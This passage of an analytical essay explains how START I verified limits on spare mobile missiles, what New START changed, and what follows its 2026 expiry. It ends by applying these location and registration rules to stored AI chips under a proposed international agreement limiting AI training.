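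An undeclared factory would have caused the same problem after 1995. The treaty required 90 days' notice before the first missile left a new plant, but a government hiding a plant would not give that notice. Its missiles would never pass the monitors or be counted in the equation. The rules on first-stage motors gave the other side a chance to detect such a plant earlier, by finding parts being shipped to it.

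The records could also have gaps during a crisis, because a side that suspended its notices for an operational dispersal did not have to resume them until three days after it announced that the dispersal had ended. The factory monitors would still count new missiles as they left, but the other side would not know from the notices where they had gone.

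## Inspecting the declared sites

The notices and serial numbers let each side check the other's records for consistency, but only a visit could establish whether a depot held the declared number of missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, START I allowed 12 types of on-site inspection. Six of these concern spare missiles, not counting the visits to watch missiles being destroyed.

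| Inspection | When | Limit | Use for spare missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | Days 85 to 205 after entry into force | One at each site, ten at a time | Checks the starting count |
| Data update | From day 205 | 15 a year, two at any one site | Checks later counts |
| Suspect-site | From day 165 | Drawn from the same 15, two at any one site | Looks for secret assembly at listed plants |
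| New facility | Within 60 days of the owner's notice | One at each new site | Checks a new site's first count |
| Close-out | Within 60 days of notice that a site has closed | One at each closed site | Checks that the site has shut down |
| Formerly declared facility | After a site has closed | Three a year, two at any one site | Checks that the owner has not reopened it |

The negotiators had planned the baseline inspections for days 45 to 165. The treaty's joint commission later postponed them by 40 days, according to the amended text in the US Department of State's *Inspection Protocol*, so they ran from the end of February to the end of June 1995.

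Ten baseline inspections could take place at once. Neither side had more than ten storage and repair sites for missiles in 1990. If that was still true in 1995, the other side could have put a team at every site on the same day, and the owner could not have presented the same missiles as the stock of two depots. Only one data update inspection could take place at a time, so inspectors later had to rely on serial numbers to detect this kind of deception.

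"Suspect-site" inspections were limited to certain plants, so the name is misleading; inspectors could not use them to follow up a suspicion about any place they chose. The treaty listed six plants: Ogden, Sacramento and Magna in the United States, and Zlatoust, Bershet' and Petropavlovsk in the Soviet Union. The inspections were meant to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles or their first stages there. A plant also joined the list when permanent monitoring at its exits ended, or if it began making missiles at least as large as a mobile ICBM without such monitoring.

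According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty commentary, the suspect-site visits shared the quota of 15 because the negotiators did not want to split it between a very long list of sites and a very short one, and because they could not predict where visits would be most useful in later years. Every visit to Zlatoust therefore left one fewer for the depots.

### Why the treaty capped storage sites at 50

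A fixed quota of visits covers a smaller share of sites as the number of sites grows, so Article IV allowed each side no more than 50 storage and repair sites for ICBMs and submarine missiles combined. If all 15 visits in a year went to different storage or repair sites, they would cover 30 percent of 50 sites but only 3 percent of 500. The treaty commentary says that if the number of sites were unlimited, such a quota would offer "no hope" of confidence in the limits.

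In practice the inspectors could not use all 15 visits this way, because the same quota had to cover missile bases, submarine bases, bomber bases, test ranges and training facilities. The table includes a case in which only five visits go to storage and repair sites. The last column is based on inspectors choosing the sites for those five visits at random each year.

| Storage and repair sites | Share visited in a year with 15 visits | Share visited in a year with 5 visits | Chance of visiting a particular site within three years, with 5 visits a year |
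|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| 50 | 30% | 10% | 27% |
| 500 | 3% | 1% | 3% |

An owner who spreads an excess over several depots runs a greater risk of detection. Suppose five depots each hold ten undeclared missiles, and inspectors visit 15 sites at random. If there are 50 sites, the chance that they visit at least one of the five depots is about 85 percent. If there are 500, it is about 14 percent.

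The cap on declared sites prevented a government from weakening the inspections later by declaring hundreds of small warehouses. It was five times what either side needed in 1990, so neither had to close a depot. Because each side had ten or fewer sites, even five visits a year made it risky to keep extra missiles in a declared depot for long.

### A visit to a depot

Suppose an American team wants to inspect a depot declared to hold 50 SS-25s. The team can have up to ten members, all from a list of at most 400 people the host has already accepted. It flies to a designated point of entry, and the host knows an inspection is coming but not where. At 8 a.m., the time it gave in its notice, the team names the depot.

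The host then has until 9 a.m. to freeze the site, after which no missile, canister, launcher or closed vehicle large enough to hide a missile may leave. It has until 5 p.m. to bring the inspectors there. Until they arrive, the host's staff enforce the freeze, and for up to eight hours the other side can check it only by satellite or other remote means. A crew with a missile already loaded could also drive away in the first hour. The host would then have no lawful explanation for the missile being on the road unless it later reported a transit to another permitted site.

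When the team arrives, an escort has an hour to brief it. The escort gives the number and type of missiles, first stages and empty canisters at the depot, and explains the absence of anything that should be there. The team also receives a site diagram showing where each item is. Because the owner must give this precise account before the search begins, it cannot later dismiss an extra missile as a clerical error. During the briefing, the team leader can send at least two inspectors to check departing vehicles.

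The inspection can last 24 hours, or 32 if the escort agrees. Inspectors may patrol the fence and stand at the exits, and no vehicle may leave until they have checked it or said they do not intend to. They may also wait at the doors of a building before searching it, which stops the staff from moving a missile out as the team enters.

Under the US Department of State's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*, inspectors first check whether a building and its door are large enough for a missile. If either is too small, they have no right to look further. Otherwise, the escort must show them the whole interior, and they check each vehicle, container and covered object inside in the same way. Something counts as large enough if every relevant dimension is at least 97 percent of the corresponding dimension of the item they are looking for.

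At Soviet missile sites, the smallest such item was the solid rocket motor of the SS-25's first stage. Soviet negotiators accepted this but, for political reasons, would not say openly in the treaty that inspectors were looking for motors, since the treaty set no numerical limit on them. The text therefore refers to an "agreed percentage" of the first stage's length without giving the percentage. The commentary on the inspection protocol calls this phrase a euphemism for the motor. The wording let inspectors search spaces too short for a complete missile but large enough to hold its most important component.

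The rules for full and empty canisters were much the same as at the factory exits. The host also had to point out the features that identified a training model. At our hypothetical depot, the team could therefore establish that it held no more than 50 SS-25s and that their numbers matched the records.

Inspection could not establish as firmly that there were at least 50 real missiles, because the owner might have hidden one for a breakout and left a dummy in its canister. The SS-25 launches from its canister, so the owner would have needed a second canister for the hidden missile and would have had to keep that canister out of the records too.

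The host could also make a search harder without refusing it. The escort usually chose which method to use first, though the result had to satisfy the inspectors. If that method required equipment that the inspectors had not brought, or that had broken through no fault of the host, the host did not have to offer another method. Only the escort could take photographs. If a question remained open, the escort took two, one for each government. Both sides could add their explanations to the report, which they had to finish within about four hours of the search.

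After the report, the same team could go on to another site served by the same point of entry. If it went there directly, the host had 18 hours to transport the team instead of nine.

Inspections of road-mobile missile bases took longer to begin because the launchers first had to return from patrol. For a data update inspection, the owner had 24 hours to bring them back to their restricted areas. Inspectors could then inspect only one restricted area, but they always had access to the maintenance facility, where any spares would normally be.

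### Displays for satellites

Each side could also ask the other to display launchers in the open so that satellites could photograph them. Under Article XII, crews at a road-mobile base had to open the roofs of the shelters and move the launchers beside them or halfway out. Rail crews had to pull the whole train out of its shed. A display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after it, so the launchers stayed in the open for at least six hours. This gave satellites time to pass overhead, although clouds could still block their view.

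Each side could make seven requests a year, with no more than two for any one road-mobile base or train parking site. A request for road launchers could cover only one base and no more than 10 percent of the road-mobile force, or 28 of the 288 SS-25 launchers in service in September 1990. Seven such requests would have covered 196 launchers, about two thirds of the force, but left no requests for trains or bombers, which shared the quota.

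The displays applied only to launchers inside the chosen areas, so launchers on patrol did not have to return. The displays did not cover spare missiles, but they could help check the number of spares indirectly. A government that understated its spares would also have had to overstate its deployed launchers, and a display could reveal that a declared launcher was missing.

### Exercises

When mobile launchers left their bases for a declared exercise, the other side could not choose a participating base for a data update or warhead inspection, or ask for a display there. Each side could hold two such exercises in any two-year period. This suspension was much narrower than the one for a crisis because it applied only to the participating bases. Inspectors could still visit the depots, where most of the spare missiles were likely to be.

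The negotiators also made it hard to use an exercise to avoid inspection. If the other side had already chosen a base for inspection, that inspection had to finish before the base could take part in an exercise. Neither side could hold an exercise during the baseline period, so the first counts came before any planned dispersal.

After an exercise, the other side could inspect up to 40 percent of the participating bases, which meant three when eight SS-25 bases took part. But the inspectors looked only for launchers and the missiles on them, and did not search for anything smaller. To count the spare missiles at a base, the inspecting side had to use one of its 15 data update visits.

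### Disputes between 1995 and 2002

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission handled disputes that arose from inspections. Its members were the treaty's five parties, according to the US Department of State's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*. No outside judge could impose a ruling on them, and they often agreed on a practical arrangement without resolving the legal disagreement.

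The U.S. State Department's published collection of unclassified statements covers December 1995 to March 2002. Most of them give the American version, so Russian complaints usually appear only in American replies. None contains an accusation that either side had more than 250 spare mobile missiles. Several concern where mobile equipment was and whether inspectors could identify it.

One of these disputes arose because Russia lacked the money to finish the shelters for nine SS-25 launchers at Drovyanaya and nine at Yoshkar-Ola, so it housed them in the two bases' maintenance facilities. That put deployed launchers in the same part of the base as any spare missiles. In August 2000 the United States accepted this as a temporary measure, provided that any warhead inspection or satellite display of those launchers covered the unfinished restricted area at the same time. Without that condition,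 Russia could have kept nine launchers in the maintenance facility and another nine in the new shelters. The United States planned to review progress after about two years and said it would withdraw its consent if Russia did the same elsewhere.

At Plesetsk, Russia planned to absorb the training facility into the neighboring test range. It argued that launchers carrying training models could be at any declared site. The United States read Article IV as confining them to training facilities, but in July 1999 it said it would not object to 20 at the enlarged range, compared with the original special limit of 12. It withdrew that statement a year later. The concession was considerable because the separation rules were supposed to keep training launchers away from real missiles, and a test range had both training launchers and real missiles.

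The location rules also came up at Perm', where Russia proposed to destroy solid-fuel missiles. In May 1996 the American delegation welcomed Russian assurances that the work would follow the treaty, but warned that the location rules applied to even a few mobile ICBMs kept there. Missiles awaiting destruction were still spare missiles, and the plant could also be used to store them.

Measuring missiles caused problems in both Russia and Ukraine. In June 1997 the United States urged Ukraine to let inspectors measure SS-24s that still had a coupling device attached, although the commission had not yet finished the text on how to do it. With Russia, the problem was measuring canisters already on launchers. Under a compromise of March 2002, American inspectors could make one measurement a year of an SS-25 canister on a road launcher, one of each variant and one of each new type. Russia would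 also supply photographs of the parts that linked each canister to its launcher. The United States still held that the treaty already gave it a broader right. One measurement a year could confirm the dimensions of a type, but inspectors still had to identify most of the other canisters on launchers by eye.

### Russian complaints

Russian inspectors had a similar problem with American warheads. Covers hid the reentry vehicles on Minuteman III missiles, and the inspectors were not satisfied that each missile carried only the permitted three. American escorts began loosening the covers so that they draped over the warheads and showed their approximate shape, and also let inspectors see the lower part of the front section. In June 1997 the United States said that these changes should fully resolve the matter, but insisted that its earlier practice had been lawful.

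Russia also objected to the way American staff had prepared the front of a Peacekeeper for an inspection at F.E. Warren Air Force Base on April 14, 1997. The United States again said it had complied, but it supplied a photograph of the arrangement and promised to use the same arrangement in future. These complaints were about warheads on deployed missiles, but they involved the same conflict as with canisters, since the host wanted to protect a weapon's design and the inspector wanted to see enough of the weapon to count it.

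The complaint most relevant to counting spares concerned the Minuteman I, an old American missile with a first stage the same size as those of the Minuteman II and III. Russia argued that a stored Minuteman I should count as a Minuteman III. The United States labeled its 26 Minuteman I first stages, but the Russian objection had some force, because a label applied by the owner is weak proof of what is underneath. The United States pointed out that the classification made no difference, because START I set no limit on the number of spare silo missiles. The same dispute over a mobile type would have mattered, because the treaty did limit spare mobile missiles.

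After a question was raised about an above-ground launcher at Vandenberg, the American test range in California, the United States issued a new site diagram that included the launcher in the area open to inspection. The two governments never settled their argument over how much of a Peacekeeper missile to destroy.

The reductions went ahead despite these disputes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022) says that the parties completed them in 2001 and kept to the treaty's standards for its remaining eight years, and it counts START I among the most successful arms control agreements. That judgment is based on the cuts in deployed forces, which satellites could track far more easily than the contents of depots.

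### Places that inspectors could not choose

None of the 12 types of inspection gave a team the right to go to an undeclared place. Teams could visit only the sites that the inspected country had listed, currently or in the past, and the plants on the suspect-site list. If an American satellite photographed what looked like an SS-25 canister at an undeclared place, the United States could not send its next inspection team there.

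If the United States sighted a missile outside the declared sites, it could raise the sighting in the joint commission, but only Russia could offer a visit to settle the matter. A government with 30 missiles above the ceiling therefore had a reason to keep them away from its depots, where inspectors could arrive within nine hours of naming the site and count them. Elsewhere, satellites, informants or accidents could still reveal the missiles, but inspectors could not visit uninvited. Declining to offer a visit would not have broken an inspection quota or deadline, and the United States would have had to decide how far to treat the refusal as evidence of a violation.

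## Why New START dropped the limit on spare missiles

START I's limits, notices and inspections ended when the treaty expired on December 5, 2009. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed its successor, New START, in Prague on April 8, 2010, and it entered into force on February 5, 2011. The *New START Treaty* limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 deployed and nondeployed launchers and bombers. None of these limits applied to missiles in storage, so each side could keep as many spares as it wanted.

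### Which rules survived

New START kept START I's list of permitted places almost unchanged. Its Article IV still confines nondeployed missiles to listed kinds of facility, such as factories, depots and test ranges, and allows up to 30 days for each transit between them. It also still bans prototypes at the maintenance facilities of missile bases.

| Subject | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
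| Spare mobile missiles | 250 | No limit |
| Places for spare missiles | Listed kinds only | Listed kinds only |
| Spares at a mobile missile base | Two of each type | No limit |
| Distance between depots and launchers | Usually 100 km | No minimum in Article IV |
| Nondeployed mobile launchers | 110 | Part of the total of 800 |
| New mobile missile leaving its factory | Monitors at the exit | Notice 48 hours before |
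| Serial numbers | Mobile missiles | All ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers |

The records covered more weapons than before, and the shared database gave the location of each one. A party would therefore break the treaty if one of its spares was found at an unlisted facility or away from its location in the database, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). Each side could make up to 18 inspection visits a year, during which inspectors could read the serial numbers of spare missiles.

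New START also changed when a missile becomes a spare. Under START I, an empty launcher still counted as loaded. Under New START, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a missile and its launcher both became nondeployed when a crew separated them for any reason, and the owner had five days to report the change. If a division with 36 missiles sent three to a repair plant, the records would show 33 deployed missiles and three spares, for the correct total of 36. A strict count under START I would have given 39, because the three empty launchers would still have counted as loaded.

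### Why the location rule outlasted the ceiling

The rule on where spare missiles could be stored was probably more useful than the limit on their number, because it works on its own and the limit is very hard to check without it.

Dropping the limit also removed one motive for hiding missiles. A country with 300 spares no longer had to hide 50 of them to appear compliant. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010) argues similarly that, under the treaty as a whole, Russia could lawfully build much of what it might otherwise have built in secret.

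New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers serves part of the purpose of START I's limit on spare missiles. According to the official analysis, it is meant to prevent breakout by restricting the number of empty launchers available for loading. A side with 700 deployed missiles, 100 empty launchers and no bombers can quickly add only 100 missiles, whether it has 100 spares or 1,000. Under START I, too, the supply of launchers determined most of what a side could add with declared equipment. But the 800 limit does not restrict reloading, because a launcher that has fired can take another missile.

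The location rule survived only partly because it was useful. It also applied to both American and Russian missiles, while the ceiling on mobile missiles in practice restricted only Russia, which made the ceiling easier for Russian negotiators to challenge.

### The case for dropping the ceiling

Russia pressed for looser rules on mobile missiles partly because the existing rules were one-sided. Its officials also argued that mobile missiles made its forces more likely to survive an attack and so strengthened stability, and the United States agreed. New START therefore let deployed mobile launchers go anywhere in the field. Without fixed deployment areas, there was no longer a boundary from which to measure the 100 km in the old rule for road-mobile missiles.

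American officials were also less worried about a hidden reserve. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Soviet Union had built dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, while Russia was adding fewer than ten a year to its force. At ten a year, Russia would have needed 25 years to build 250 spares, even if it deployed none of the new missiles. It could have built a reserve faster by storing missiles from retired launchers, but those missiles were older and the United States had records of them.

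According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, some estimates of Soviet weapons production from before START I proved too high once inspectors began visiting Russian bases. This supports the Joint Chiefs' 1989 skepticism about the importance of Soviet reloads, although the committee did not say whether the inflated estimates included spare missiles.

Views of reloading had also changed. To reload in the field, Russia would have to send spare missiles and loading equipment out with its launchers, keep them intact, and load the missiles while under American attack. The Congressional Research Service called this no longer credible and noted that Russia had not practiced it. The lack of practice is weaker evidence than it seems, because START I banned rapid reload and allowed only two transporter-loaders for each missile type at a deployment area. A country that complied would have had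 little chance to practice large-scale reloading.

Cost was another reason to simplify the rules. In July 2009 Obama and Medvedev agreed that the new treaty's verification should be cheaper than START I's. A limit on missiles can force a country to destroy the excess, and the Senate committee described START I's standards for converting and destroying weapons as "unbearably expensive." Inspectors had to spend up to several weeks a year at elimination sites watching the whole process, while under New START they checked only the result.

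The United States still could not necessarily count Russia's reserve precisely. In 1992 Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, testified that US agencies would have difficulty counting nondeployed mobile missiles. By 2010 he supported New START as secretary of defense, but the committee expected the same difficulty to continue. The Congressional Research Service was more confident because the United States had tracked missiles entering and leaving the Russian force for 15 years. Both assessments could be right, since US knowledge could be much better than in the 1980s and still leave a margin of error.

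The bigger change was that this margin mattered less. Gates told the committee that Russia could not cheat on New START in a militarily significant way. American submarines at sea would survive however many extra warheads Russia had, and the United States could respond by putting more warheads on its own missiles and bombers. This reasoning follows a standard that Scowcroft's staff had offered Bush in 1989, which was to detect important cheating in time to respond rather than to detect all cheating.

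### The end of monitoring at Votkinsk

American monitors left Votkinsk when START I expired, after more than 20 years at the factory. Russia had said years earlier that it would oppose keeping them there, because Russian inspectors had no comparable American factory to monitor. The Senate committee said that the monitors were less needed without a separate limit on mobile missiles. Neither the George W. Bush administration nor the Obama administration insisted on keeping them.

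In their place, Russia had to announce each new solid-fuel missile, with its serial number, at least 48 hours before it left the factory. The United States could then point a satellite at the plant and, in the committee's words, "perhaps observe the event."

Satellites are a weaker check on missile production than monitors at the factory exit. Suppose the factory ships 12 missiles but announces only ten. Monitors would count all 12, but a satellite would have to catch the two unannounced departures without knowing when to look. The owner would then have to hide those two missiles outside the declared depots, in breach of the location rule, because inspectors at a depot might notice that their numbers were missing from the database. Once the monitors had gone, the United States therefore depended more on that rule to expose secret production.

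In minority views published with the committee's report, five Republican senators (James Risch, Jim DeMint, John Barrasso, Roger Wicker and James Inhofe) objected to the change. They argued that mobile missiles were the hardest type for satellites to monitor, and that uncertainty about Russian production would grow substantially. They also noted that Gates had conceded that U.S. ability to monitor the treaty would decline over time.

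The senators pointed out that the United States had carried out roughly 600 inspections under START I, or about 40 a year, compared with a maximum of 18 a year under New START. That comparison overstates the loss, because some of the new inspections combined tasks that had required two visits, and Russia had fewer sites left to inspect. Their argument about production is stronger. They also warned that cheating brings a greater advantage as arsenals shrink, much as Scowcroft's staff had told Bush in 1989.

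### Could reloads follow a launcher?

In *Does New START Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs*, published on his New Paradigms Forum website in April 2010, Christopher Ford observed that Article II limits deployed missiles and all launchers but not nondeployed missiles, and that warheads on stored missiles do not count toward the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. He concluded that a road-mobile launcher could travel with any number of nuclear-armed reloads and the vehicles needed to load them, because the treaty did not limit those reloads "in any way."

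Ford was right about the numbers but overlooked Article IV. Even one spare missile following a launcher on patrol would violate the treaty, because it would be neither at a listed facility nor in transit between facilities. A satellite image of the convoy could be enough to expose the violation. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty's Fifth Agreed Statement also prohibits systems designed for rapid reload.

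A slightly different version of Ford's scenario would have been legal under New START. Russia could have filled a declared depot with several hundred spares and sent its launchers to patrol nearby. START I would have limited both the number of spares and their distance from the launchers, but New START limited neither. The spares would have broken the location rule only when they left the depot to meet the launchers. In a war, the launchers could have driven to the depot instead, if it had survived.

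New START therefore did more to prevent reloading in the field than Ford recognized, but it did less than START I to keep a large reserve away from launchers. Like spares kept at a base, such a reserve would have mattered most if Russia fired first, while its depots were intact.

### The dispute over rail launchers

Ford's other objection concerned rail launchers. New START's Protocol defines a mobile launcher as the mechanism that raises and launches a missile together with the "self-propelled device" that carries it. A railcar is not self-propelled, so Ford inferred that rail launchers might fall outside the limits of 700 and 800, even with missiles on board. If so, a country could build any number of them and keep their missiles a few hours from being ready to fire. He admitted that he might have misread the text and invited the administration to correct him.

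The administration replied that the treaty's general definition of an ICBM launcher covers any device used to hold, prepare and launch an ICBM, including one on a railcar. Gates told the Senate committee that the text did not mention rail launchers because neither side had any. Russia had eliminated its last SS-24 launcher in 2007.

The treaty's text supports the administration on the main limits. Article III counts every deployed and nondeployed "launcher of ICBMs" toward the limit of 800, and the Protocol defines both categories without requiring a launcher to be self-propelled. Ford quoted those definitions but then wrote that the Protocol left "deployed ICBM launcher" and "non-deployed ICBM launcher" undefined. His argument works only if "ICBM launcher" and "launcher of ICBMs" mean different things, and nothing in the treaty suggests they do.

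He had still found a gap in the detailed rules. Some provisions apply only to a "mobile launcher," including the 30-day limit on transit and the procedures for destroying road launchers. A new rail launcher would have counted toward the limit of 800, but the parties would have had to agree on how to inspect and destroy it. Gates and Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, said that the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission would work out these arrangements. The committee expected no disagreement with Russia, but recommended that the Senate record the American interpretation in a formal understanding attached to its consent.

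The gap did not affect spare missiles because the location rule covers every nondeployed ICBM, whatever kind of launcher it is made for. A spare missile for a train would have had to stay in the same listed places as one for a truck.

### After New START

On February 3, 2021, the two governments extended New START for five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. According to Wikipedia's *New START*, Russia suspended its participation on February 21, 2023, but said it would stay within the numerical limits.

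Russia's promise did not cover spare missiles, because New START had no numerical limit on them. If the treaty had kept a ceiling like START I's, the promise would have included it, although the United States would have had no inspections to check compliance. A rule on where missiles may be stored is harder to preserve through such a promise, because the other side needs a current list of sites from the owner to recognize a violation.

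New START expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor. Vladimir Putin had proposed that both countries keep to its central limits for another year. Donald Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me," but apparently did not answer the proposal before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Even if he had accepted, those limits would not have restricted the number of missiles in storage or where Russia could keep them.

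New START's location rule, required notices and depot inspection rights lost legal force when the treaty expired. The United States can still watch Russian depots by satellite, but keeping a spare missile at an unlisted location no longer violates the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists warns that funding cuts at the State Department and other US agencies have reduced the country's capacity to carry out a follow-on agreement.

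Public information about Russia's reserve was limited even while the treaty was working. Article VII let the United States publish Russia's totals for deployed missiles, warheads and launchers, but required Russia's agreement to publish the number of spares. In 2010 the Senate committee expected that number to remain uncertain even with regular inspections. The old records still give US analysts a starting point, but they become less useful as new missiles leave the Votkinsk plant.

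China was never a party to START I or New START, so neither treaty required it to declare its spare mobile missiles or where it kept them. Any American estimate of Chinese reloads has to rest on intelligence, without declared totals or serial numbers to check it against.

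## Writing location rules for unused AI chips

Researchers have proposed rules for AI chips similar to those for spare missiles. Developers train advanced AI models by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, so governments could limit training by controlling the chips. An agreement to do this would have to cover unused chips, because an owner with enough of them in storage could connect them and finish a banned training run before other governments responded.

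A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, contains detailed rules of this kind. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s working at half their peak speed would take two years to perform that many operations. At the same efficiency, 1,600 chips taken from storage would need about a week, and 10,000 would need 28 hours. The owner would also need servers, network equipment and a power supply.

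### What counts as an unused chip

A distributor may have a chip in a warehouse because nobody has bought or collected it yet. A buyer may have taken delivery but still be waiting for a building or a power connection. An agreement could also create unused chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a provision of the draft under which owners would switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. An owner may also retire a chip because it has broken or newer ones do the same work more cheaply.

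These chips could return to use at very different speeds. A chip switched off but left in its rack needs only electricity, while a boxed chip also needs a server, cooling and a network. A chip retired for economic reasons still works, and a government in a hurry may not care that it uses more power than a newer model.

START I set different limits for deployed and nondeployed missiles, so it had to define which missiles counted as nondeployed. The draft applies the same location rules to a chip whether or not it is running, so it mostly avoids having to define an unused chip. If unused chips had stricter rules, an owner could run a trivial program on a warehouse full of them and declare them in use.

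### How many chips might be idle

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings for only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere.

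Those figures sort chips only by owner and location, so they do not show how many are idle. They do show that a large idle stock could exist. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. If 1 percent of the 20.2 million were idle, and each had the capacity of an H100, that would be 202,000 chips, or 126 stocks of 1,600. The low share of located chips is weaker evidence of what governments could find, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used only public sources.

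The number of chips waiting for installation depends on how fast factories ship them and how long each one waits. If, hypothetically, factories shipped 10 million a year and the average wait was two months, about 1.7 million would be idle at any time. Halving the wait would halve the stock. A large reserve can therefore build up because construction or grid connections are late, even if no one intends to hoard chips.

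Retired chips could become a large category too. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years. If chips lasted four years and the total held steady at 20.2 million, owners would retire about 5 million a year.

### Declared facilities

Article V of the draft would require each country to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a facility it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections. A covered cluster is a set of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would reach the limit by accident.

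Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. Owners of large data centers could keep them where they are if they accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

Whether unused chips count depends on the wording of the threshold. Article V describes a cluster by its capacity, so a pallet of 100 boxed H100s would count even though nobody has wired them together. The notes to the article also describe clusters as sets of "interconnected chips." If connection were the only test, the rule would not apply to a warehouse of boxed chips, however many it held, until someone connected them.

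The draft also requires each country to keep the number of sites low enough to monitor. The Technical Body could order a country to consolidate further, and the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from at least one international airport. But it sets no maximum number of sites like START I's limit of 50. A fixed number would be easier to enforce, because without one, two governments could disagree for months about whether 400 warehouses were too many to monitor.

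### Lots of fewer than 16

Stocks below the 16-chip threshold may stay outside the declared facilities. An owner could therefore divide 1,600 chips into 107 lots, none with more than 15. The draft forbids owners from splitting up a cluster to stay below the threshold, bringing the lots back together, or rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring. But a single lot of 15 is not a violation, so an inspector who found one would have to connect it to the others through sales records, a witness or evidence of a shared plan.

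Scher and colleagues chose the threshold partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. They consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They leave open a lower threshold, perhaps 8 H100-equivalents, which would force a cheater to use more hiding places but would also bring more legitimate owners under the agreement.

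Under the draft, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which is a weak safeguard against a patient buyer. Scher and colleagues considered requiring all such chips to be registered, but rejected the idea because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters.

Scher and colleagues also discuss introducing the rules in stages. In the first 10 days, owners would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and in the next 30 days, those with more than 10,000. This would give inspectors time to expand their work, but they acknowledge it would also give states more opportunities to hide chips. Boxed chips would be the easiest to hide because they need no power or cooling.

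### Registers and transfers

Each country would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where available.

Between updates, inspectors could rely on transfer notices. A country would have to announce any planned movement of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and get the Technical Body's approval. Inspectors could then watch the move. This is much stricter than the rule for spare missiles, under which owners usually reported a move within 48 hours after it ended. But the draft allows emergency transfers for safety or security, with notice as soon as practicable.

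For example, the latest register might list 5,000 chips at a storage site. If notices since then report 1,000 chips leaving and 400 arriving, inspectors should find 4,400. If they count only 4,300, the missing 100 could perform 10^24 operations in about four months. A discrepancy of about 2 percent at one site would therefore be worth investigating, though it might be a paperwork error.

New chips come under Article VI, which calls for monitoring from the manufacture of the memory and processors through packaging, assembly, sale and installation. Where monitoring is not possible, production would have to stop. The monitoring covers the distributor's warehouse, but neither article limits how long a chip may stay there. START I allowed a missile no more than 30 days in transit. Without a similar deadline, a distributor could lawfully keep a monitored reserve of chips for years while waiting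 for a political decision to use it.

Articles V and VI set no limit on stored chips comparable to START I's limit of 250 nondeployed mobile ICBMs. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could limit annual production to prevent stockpiling, but the reserve could still grow. If the limit were 5 million chips a year and owners installed only 4 million, the reserve would grow by a million each year.

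### Surplus and broken chips

Under Article V, a broken, surplus or retired chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision, and they need permission to reuse or sell the parts. START I similarly treated launch canisters as containing missiles.

The rule addresses false claims that chips have failed. If a data center has 100,000 H100s, 5 percent fail each year, and inspectors certify destruction every three months, about 1,250 failed chips will be awaiting certification at the end of each quarter. Without the rule, the owner could label 300 working chips as failures and remove them from the register. Together, those 300 chips could perform 10^24 operations in 39 days.

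If owners retired 5 million chips a year, inspectors would have to certify the destruction of nearly 14,000 a day. They could do this in large batches at a few shredding plants, but they would have to check what went into the shredder, because it is hard to tell from a crushed circuit board which chip was on it. The draft leaves the methods of destruction to a later annex.

### What the draft takes from START I

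Scher and colleagues cite START I several times as a precedent, and one of the citations is wrong. They argue for keeping AI chips apart from other computers partly on the grounds that Article III made monitoring easier by forbidding ICBMs at the same sites as space launch facilities. The rules separating missile bases from space launch facilities are in Article IV, paragraphs 4(a) and 11(c), while Article III contains the rules for counting missiles. The treaty also allowed a limited number of ICBMs at space launch facilities.

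The purpose was also different. According to the US government's official analysis, the 100 km rule, which includes paragraph 11(c), was meant to hinder reloading.

This mistake does little harm to the proposal, because Scher and colleagues have a separate reason for it. Ordinary computers in the same building as AI chips could make it harder to verify what the chips are doing. They concede that separating the two is not strictly necessary and could be inconvenient, since many data centers house both. START I's cap on storage and repair sites would be a better precedent, because it served the same purpose as the draft's rule against having too many chip sites.

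The draft has no rule that serves the purpose of paragraph 11(c). It sets no minimum distance between boxed chips and empty server racks, so an owner could keep both in one declared building.

### Physical counts and location signals

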